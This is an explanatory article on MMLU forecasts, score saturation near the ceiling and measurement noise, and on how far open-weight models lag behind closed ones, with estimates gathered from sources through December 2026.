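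Adding 10.8 points to 74.2% gives 85%. A separate list of likely improvements, including better prompts and further gains in science subjects, added 5 points and gave 79.2%. Steinhardt leaned towards a median of 83%, then lowered it to 82% because there might be no new record-setting language model. He had counted six such models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%.

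He correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, not from work aimed at MMLU. GPT-4 got its score with the ordinary five-shot prompt. It did not write out its reasoning or look up information, which he had listed as possible sources of improvement. In his review, he concluded that scaling had contributed somewhat more than he expected and the other methods less.

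That conclusion is partly a guess, since OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training secret. Steinhardt noted that companies may use fine-tuning and other techniques without reporting them, so some of the increase could have come from training on the test task.

His starting point mattered as much as his estimate of the trend. If he had added the same 10.8 points to Chinchilla's actual score, he would have predicted about 78%. Scores rose by 18.9 points in the year after Chinchilla, or 1.6 a month, so the slowdown he allowed for did not happen.

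### The questions for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts for MMLU scores were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The 93% forecast surprised Steinhardt because a single model with that score would match specialists across a wide range of written exams.

Metaculus settled the 2023 part of the question at 86.4%, but its *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) was still listed as "waiting to be resolved" in November 2025, months after it closed. Under the rules in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, the result is the highest score that a developer officially reports for a model not specifically trained on MMLU data. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% from December 2023 appears to qualify, which would put the 2024 result at 90% or more, at least two points above the median forecast. For 2025, leading models were already above 90%, close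 to the maximum score, so a forecast of 93% cannot have been far off.

When forecasts are judged against the highest reported score, forecasters are also predicting how developers will run the test. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways. Nobody forecasting in 2022 could have known about the unusual procedure Google would use for Gemini Ultra.

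Forecasts also become easier as the deadline approaches, so their dates matter. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MATH score in 2025 to be 52%. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, and the final community forecast was 95%. By the end, the Metaculus forecasters could see nearly all the results, so they were not necessarily better at forecasting than Hypermind's.

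### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

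The tournament asked about MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, reports that both groups were too pessimistic about AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. QuALITY tests how well models understand long texts.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
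|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Outcomes that well-calibrated forecasters rate at 7.2% happen about once in 14 cases, so the MMLU result alone would be weak evidence of poor calibration. Four such results are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent surprises, because better language models raised all the scores together. The experts' advantage may also reflect the forecasts of very few people. Hadshar counts only five to nine AI specialists on the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

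The experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

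The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. MMLU scores were changing fast, so a simple rule would not necessarily have predicted them. A no-change forecast from October 2022 would have been about 15 points too low by 2024.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters had very little data in 2021. The list of results in Steinhardt's post has no new dated entry between October 2020, a month after MMLU came out, and December 2021, when DeepMind published Gopher's score. A forecaster in August 2021 could see one large model well above chance and ten months without visible progress. The lack of data is a good excuse for the first miss, but not for Hypermind's second, because Gopher's and Chinchilla's scores were public by July 2022.

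The errors were also partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters who were very unsure could not always express it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions, thought there was about a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the 2022 MMLU result. But a limit on width does not explain why the central estimates were so low. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt hired separately, used software without the limit, yet the June 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

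In the comments on Steinhardt's review, a participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament asked whether Hypermind's 2023 results included forecasts from 2022 that nobody had updated. The participant also suspected that showing the current record next to each question had pulled less informed forecasters towards it. Neither idea has been tested. The same person did not forecast on the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did, so at least one well-informed participant's knowledge was missing from the forecast.

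The tournament offers better evidence for another cause, which is that forecasters underestimated how much companies would scale up their models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run of 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. The tournament's forecasters also expected spending to grow by at most about 20% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Forecasters who expect training budgets to grow that slowly will also expect MMLU scores to rise slowly, even if they know exactly how scores depend on compute. Epoch AI's average error of 6 points for a tenfold extrapolation applies only when the analyst knows how much compute the new model used.

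### Forecasts for newer benchmarks

By 2025, forecasters had several years of results to learn from. In a survey at the start of that year by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of December. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents may not have seen. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts.

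| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

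These forecasts were generally better than the early ones for MMLU and MATH. Two were almost exactly right and one was too high. But the Cybench forecast predicted only 27 points of the 47-point rise, about the same share as Hypermind's first MMLU forecast. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

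The respondents were also a different kind of group. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from asking people who already expected fast progress.

Forecasters who expect fast progress can overestimate it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Some forecasts still underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra writes that her January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too low by early March.

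### Do wrong MMLU forecasts mean wrong beliefs about AI?

A forecaster can mispredict MMLU scores and still correctly predict how useful models will become. A five-point error may result only from changes in training and testing, such as practice on similar questions, that have little practical effect.

Hypermind's errors of 10 and 14 points are harder to dismiss in this way, because people were making similar mistakes about AI's practical abilities at the time. Machine learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

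Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well, but their forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

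People can also agree on future scores but disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmark progress carries over to real work. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than other respondents but were no more accurate. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

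## What information disappears when scores approach the ceiling?

Near the ceiling, MMLU scores no longer show clearly how far apart models are or how fast they are improving. A large gain in capability adds only a point or two, and a change in how a developer runs the test can shift the score by as much.

### Equal steps, shrinking gains

The S-shaped curve described earlier produces this effect. Take a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, and let x stand for capability, with zero at the midpoint of the curve:

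score = 25% + 69% / (1 + e^(−x))

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real group of models.

| Capability (x) | Score | Gain from the previous step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | – |
| 1 | 75.4% | 16 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 10 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 5 |
| 4 | 92.8% | 2 |

The last step is as large as the first in capability, but it adds 2 points to the score instead of 16. One unit of capability adds about (s − f)(c − s) / (c − f) points, where s is the current score, f is the floor and c is the ceiling. That is 17 points at the midpoint and 1.2 points at a score of 92.8%, where a model already correctly answers nearly every question that more capability could help with.

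### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) measured how many MMLU questions are faulty, since faulty questions keep the real ceiling below 100%. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the answer key. Where they could, they traced questions to their original sources. The reviewed set is called MMLU-Redux.

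Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, after weighting each subject by its size. The errors are spread very unevenly. Reviewers found faults in 57 of the 100 Virology questions, including 33 with wrong answer keys, and in 25 of the College Chemistry questions, but in none of the questions from nine other subjects. Professional Law affects the total score more than Virology does because, although its error rate is only 18%, it supplies 11% of all the questions and so accounts for nearly a third of MMLU's errors.

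A model can still score above 93.5%, the share of questions without faults, because it can match the key on many of the faulty ones:

| Fault | Share of MMLU | What a very capable model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | Often work out the intended answer |
| More than one right answer | 1.54% | Pick the keyed one about half the time |
| No right answer | 0.62% | Guess, with about a one-in-four chance |
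| Wrong key | 1.42% | Lose the mark, unless it has memorised the key or makes the same mistake |

Such a model would score about 97% if it understood every unclear question and about 95% if it had to guess on all of them. The 94% in the example is therefore slightly low, but the exact ceiling depends on how well models interpret unclear questions.

Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones, and suggest that the models may have memorised the answer keys. But most faulty questions in both subjects have several right answers, so a model could also match the key without having seen it. The samples are also small, with 18 faulty questions in one subject and 13 in the other.

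Faulty questions account for a larger share of lost points as scores rise. Even if unclear wording causes no errors, the other faults lower a model's score by about 2.7 points. That is more than a quarter of the points lost by a model that scores 90%, but at most 7% of those lost by one that scores 60%.

Removing the faulty questions can also change rankings, although the changes are not always meaningful. Ten leading models scored 55% to 60% on all the Virology questions and 86% to 93% on the sound ones. Llama 3.1 405B moved from eighth of the ten to a four-way tie for first. But only 43 sound questions remained, so the top and bottom models differed by three correct answers.

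### Sampling error and testing procedures

For a model that scores 90% on about 14,000 questions, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,000) = 0.25 points

If two models each have an error of that size, their scores must differ by about 0.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing their answers question by question can detect smaller differences, because both models answer many of the same questions correctly.

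The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, point out that questions on one subject share topics, authors and sources, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. If a model's subject scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error for estimating its performance on a fresh set of subjects is 8/√57, or about 1.1 points. The 0.25-point figure only covers new questions on the same subjects.

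When many models have similar scores, small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. Paquin and Jain studied 1,000 open models, including seven pairs of duplicates whose scores differed by less than 0.1 points. The typical pair was one place apart in the ranking, but one pair was 11 places apart. Paquin and Jain conclude that shifts of fewer than about ten places are ordinary noise.

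Differences in testing procedure can change scores by much more than the sampling error. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change MMLU accuracy by about 5%. Some of these effects cancel out across subjects. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates each. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Over the whole test, the spread was much smaller, and the same model came first with every template.

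*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tested 11 older open models on three MMLU subjects, first with no worked examples and then with five. Adding the examples changed the models' scores by between −0.7 and +4 points.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's MMLU score from 87.2% to 88.7%, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI compared the higher score with rivals' scores obtained without such reasoning. Most of a gain like this probably comes from a minority of questions, because *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that reasoning barely changed MMLU accuracy unless the question or response contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation.

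A change to the test can alter model rankings if it affects models unequally. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the contents of the answer options, and all the models they tested lost accuracy, some more than others.

Recent models are still sensitive to such changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. That drop is as large as the gain from the last full step of capability in the example. Across all their benchmarks, a single change that preserved a question's meaning altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

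### What each kind of analysis loses

Suppose capability rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in training compute. An analyst who looks only at strong models may still conclude that compute has almost stopped helping. A straight line fitted to all five scores in the example errs in the opposite direction, predicting 105% after the next tenfold increase, when the curve gives 93.5%.

The same happens to trends over time. If capability rises by one unit a year, progress seems to be slowing when it is steady.

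Near the ceiling, scores can hide an acceleration in capability. Suppose the pace doubles in the fourth year, so capability rises from 3 to 5 instead of 4. The score rises by 2.8 points, less than the 5 points of the year before, so the chart still shows a slowdown. Only 0.8 of those 2.8 points come from the faster pace. Scales that combine several benchmarks show that progress accelerated in 2024, when the best MMLU scores were already in the high 80s.

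Rankings become less reliable near the ceiling. Suppose that differences in procedure typically shift each model's score by 1 point. Models with capabilities of 0 and 0.5 are more than 8 points apart, so the better one almost always scores higher. Models at 3.5 and 4 are only 0.8 points apart, so the weaker one scores higher about 30% of the time. Range restriction also makes MMLU less reliable for comparing similar models.

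Compression also narrows the measured gap between groups, such as open and closed models, even when the capability gap does not change. Price comparisons at a fixed score become unreliable, because changing the prompt can determine whether a model reaches a threshold of 87%.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores cannot reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level yet observed. They measure this with an index,

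S = e^(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, although the simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. Private test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them. Benchmarks that required written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.

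For a test as large as MMLU, whether top scores count as saturated depends heavily on how the analyst estimates noise. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks do not automatically look unsaturated. Suppose the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on MMLU. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is 3.7 points and the saturation index is 0.75, which counts as high. With the actual number of questions, the standard error is 0.34 points and the index is practically zero. The 3.7-point error is far larger than sampling alone would produce, but it is closer to the differences that testing procedures can cause. MMLU can therefore still separate such models if one evaluator tests them all in the same way, but not reliably if each developer tests its own.

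Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task. That is little help to someone using MMLU as a proxy, because general capability can keep rising after models have mastered MMLU's questions.

### Can a logit undo the compression?

The transformation used earlier to extrapolate scores, ln((score − f) / (c − score)), is a form of logit. In the example it recovers the original capability values exactly, so the steps become equal again. But it also magnifies any error in the score, and does so most near the ceiling:

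| True capability | Estimate if the score is 1 point too low | Estimate if the score is 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 5.65 |

Sampling error on the capability scale grows in the same way. As capability rises from 0 to 4, the standard error of the score falls from 0.41 to 0.22 percentage points, but the standard error of the capability estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.18. The logit works well for scores up to the mid-80s, but above 92% a different prompt could change a model's estimated capability by more than a full unit.

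The analyst also has to know the ceiling. The next table shows how large two equal steps in the example appear if the true ceiling is 94% but the analyst assumes a different value.

| Assumed ceiling | Apparent size of the step from 0 to 1 | Apparent size of the step from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1.03 | 2.27 |
| 94% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 96% | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.28 |

When scores are converted to logits relative to an assumed ceiling, steady progress looks like an acceleration if that ceiling is one point too low and like a sharp slowdown if it is two points too high. The logit is undefined for a model that scores above the assumed ceiling. Plausible ceilings for MMLU range from about 95% to 97%, so logits cannot be used to determine whether progress among the leading models has sped up or slowed down.

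Leaving out the guessing floor also distorts results at low scores. Paquin and Jain first used ordinary log-odds, which don't account for guessing, to test whether stronger models lose more accuracy on questions that need more reasoning steps. They found a strong correlation of −0.77. But simulated models with no such tendency produced a correlation of −0.90, because guessing keeps weak models from falling much below 25%. When Paquin and Jain accounted for the guessing floor, they found a much smaller effect.

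### Cleaner or harder questions

Removing faulty questions makes the ceiling easier to estimate, since a perfect model should then score close to 100%. This makes the logit safer to use, but scores near the ceiling remain almost as compressed. With a ceiling of 100% in the example, the last step would add 2.2 points instead of 2.0, because most of the remaining questions would still be too easy.

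The cleaning is also incomplete. Gema and colleagues reviewed about 40% of the test, and their reviewers did not always agree on which questions were faulty. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 1.0 (perfect) in Formal Logic. Language models are not yet a proven substitute for the reviewers. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, performed best, catching 83% of the faulty questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages, but it also flagged many sound ones.

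Another option is to keep only MMLU's hardest questions. Suppose two models score 92% and 91% on 14,000 questions, and an analyst drops 10,000 that both answer correctly. Their scores on the remaining 4,000 are 72% and 68.5%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 3.5, but it still consists of the same 140 questions, so the evidence that one model is better is no stronger.

Selecting hard questions also concentrates the faulty ones, because a wrong answer key makes a question look hard. About 200 of the 14,000 questions have wrong keys. If they were all selected, they would make up 5% of the harder set instead of 1.4%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that the usual error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which would include a very small subset.

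Strong models still get many new, harder questions wrong, so these questions can provide information that the old ones lack. MMLU-Pro was created partly for this reason, but it reuses some of MMLU's questions, and Gema and colleagues found that some of the original errors remain.

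## What did MMLU show about the gap between open and closed models?

By the end of 2024, the best open models scored almost as high on MMLU as the best closed ones, but they had not caught up in general. Closed models were still well ahead on harder tests, and near MMLU's ceiling a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. Estimates from 2026 put open models roughly two to ten months behind, depending on the test and how the delay is measured.

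An open model is one whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls.

### Score gap and time lag

Analysts measure the gap between open and closed models in two ways. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open model on the same date. The time lag is the delay between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it.

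The score gap can shrink while the time lag stays the same or grows. Suppose that closed models gain one unit of capability a year on the illustrative curve from the previous section.

| Case | Closed score | Open score | Score gap (points) | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 75.4% | 59.5% | 16 | 12 months |
| Year 4, open models keep pace | 92.8% | 90.7% | 2 | 12 months |
| Year 4, open models fall further behind | 92.8% | 88.8% | 4 | 18 months |

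In the last case, open models have lost six months of ground, yet a chart of MMLU scores would show them catching up.

The time lag avoids this compression, but it depends on how fast closed models improve. An open model that is one unit behind trails by a year if closed models gain one unit a year, and by six months if they gain two. A shorter lag may therefore mean only that closed models are improving faster.

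### When did an open model match GPT-4?

The best-known estimate from the MMLU period is Epoch AI's, from November 2024. According to TIME, Epoch AI analysed the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and concluded that the best open models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, gives Epoch AI's range for the lag as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

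MMLU scores are consistent with the 16-month figure. *LLaMa* (2024), a page of notes last updated on the day Llama 3.1 came out, lists the 405B model's MMLU score as 88.6%, two points above GPT-4's. The page gives the same 16 months for GSM8K and HumanEval.

Those MMLU scores are the developers' own. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) lists scores from HELM, which runs the test itself:

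| Model | Access | First release | MMLU score on HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | February 2024 | 86.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | March 2024 | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | December 2024 | 87.2% |

Llama 3.1 405B beats GPT-4 here too, by two points, 16 months after GPT-4's release. But it scores almost exactly the same as Claude 3 Opus, which was only four months old when Llama came out. Both gaps are correct, but the first measures how long after a closed model's release Llama overtook it, and the second how long after a closed model's release Llama matched it.

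The release dates add further uncertainty. Google and Anthropic both updated their models in autumn 2024 without changing the names, and the table gives the date of the first version. If HELM's 87.3% is for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 was about two months behind it rather than six.

The same ambiguity appears on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, level with GPT-4o, which was released 71 days earlier, according to Epoch AI's page on the Llama model. The open model's lag is about two months if measured from GPT-4o and 16 months if measured from GPT-4, although the two closed models are only two points apart. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score is larger than that, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.

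Open models were slow to match GPT-4 on at least one other benchmark, though. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. There, too, more than a year passed before an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched GPT-4.

### Level on MMLU, behind on other tests

Comparisons between countries raised the same problem. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2025 compared the leading US and Chinese models on four benchmarks. One of them, MMMU, consists of university-level questions that include images.

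| Benchmark | US lead at the end of 2023 (points) | US lead at the end of 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |

A lead of 0.3 points on MMLU is about 40 questions out of 14,000, and a different prompt could easily reverse it. The two countries' best models were tied on MMLU, but the US still led by 8 points on MMMU, the benchmark where its lead had been smallest a year earlier.

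Despite the tie, Chinese developers still trailed overall. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

MMLU scores similarly hid closed models' lead over open ones. In December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 came within 0.1 points of the highest MMLU score in the HELM table. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that month. Epoch AI found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest level of MATH. Top MMLU scores were already so high that they had little room to rise with this kind of advance.

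The US-China gap and the open-closed gap overlap because Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, while the leading US companies keep their best models closed. The overlap is partial, however, because some Chinese models are also closed, such as the Qwen models that Alibaba offers only through its own services.

### Estimates since MMLU

Analysts have since moved to harder tests and to scales that combine several benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison for the period since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found a gap of 8 points.

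A 2026 LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, measured the lag between closed and open models on 17 benchmarks. For most of them, the analysts set a threshold at every 5% and measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those crossings counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The method works only if all the important models were tested. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether that was plausible for each threshold, and the analysts overruled it where they thought it too strict, which left about 110 data points. MMLU is among the 17 benchmarks, mainly to cover the early years, and the post warns that most of its scores come from developers.

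Other estimates concern particular abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture.

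The most recent estimate, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Published | Measure | Lag of open models | Source |
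|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | ECI | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
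| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months | Raschka |

In Mozilla's figure, the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.7 over a 4.4-month lag.

Raschka's three-month figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

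### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek V3 was six months behind closed models on MMLU, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score belongs to its first version. On the ECI it was three and a half months behind, since o1-preview had passed its score in September 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with Claude 3 Opus on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which puts it nearly ten months behind.

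Combined scores can also hide opposite trends. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* compared how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. The average lag stayed flat at just under five months. The prediction in the post's title was too optimistic, since on December 3 Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

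A test is also informative for only a few years. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras and compares open and closed models on different tests in each. MMLU-Pro is one of the four tests it uses for 2022 to 2024.

### Public and private tests

Open models lag nearly twice as far behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, as on public ones. The LessWrong post suggests that developers of open models either fail to filter public test questions out of their training data or tune their models to the tests. Training on similar questions, which raised older models' MMLU scores in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, could also make the gap smaller on public benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the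 leading closed US laboratories do. But it calls their models strong and rejects the idea that they owe their position to tuning for benchmarks.

The difference has other possible causes. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and those companies' software can make a model perform slightly worse. Some private tests are also less private for closed-model developers. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to FrontierMath material, which could have helped closed models reach a given score earlier. Both problems would make open models look further behind than they are. The two sets of tests also cover different skills, and all three benchmarks that the post classes as reasoning tests are private.

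The LessWrong analysts nevertheless think the lag is probably even longer on real work than on the private tests, though they call this speculation. They reason that large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and may care less about benchmark scores.

### Which model counts as the match, and when

The lag between open and closed models grows every day until a better open model comes out. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed model it matched, by Raschka's count. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. An analyst who measures only on release days will therefore get a shorter lag than one who averages over the whole period. If open models always came out two months behind and four months apart, the lag would climb from two months to six between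 releases and average four.

The match is often uncertain. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. If Kimi K2.6's true score were two points lower, which is well within the uncertainty, the match would be GPT-5 and the lag about eight months. Luck also biases the comparison, because the first model to cross a threshold tends to have scored a little above its true level. The LessWrong post points out that this favours closed models if testers run more of them.

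Most of these estimates look backward, measuring how long ago closed models first reached the best open models' current level of performance. Analysts can't measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed model until one does. If a closed developer makes a large advance, the estimated lag therefore won't show how long that advance lasts until an open model has matched it. The lag on MMLU had the same limitation, and the test's ceiling made it worse.

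All the estimates also date models from their public release. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead of the companies' best internal systems is likely to be longer than the table shows, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### Do the policy claims survive?

Epoch AI's 2024 report argued that the lag gives policymakers and laboratories time to assess new capabilities before open models acquire them. That time matters because nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites can remove a model, but developers cannot make sure that users of existing copies install later fixes.

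The argument still holds, but a government that planned on having a year would now have too little time. The 2026 report puts the lead of closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the estimates for cybersecurity are six to seven months. Open models that far behind can already do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

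Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME in 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models kept widening, regulators could concentrate on closed models, because new dangers would appear in closed models first. If the gap narrowed, she said, regulators would have to think much harder about open models, which have no central company to regulate. The shrinking gap in MMLU scores suggested the second case, and Epoch AI expected the lag to shorten quickly.

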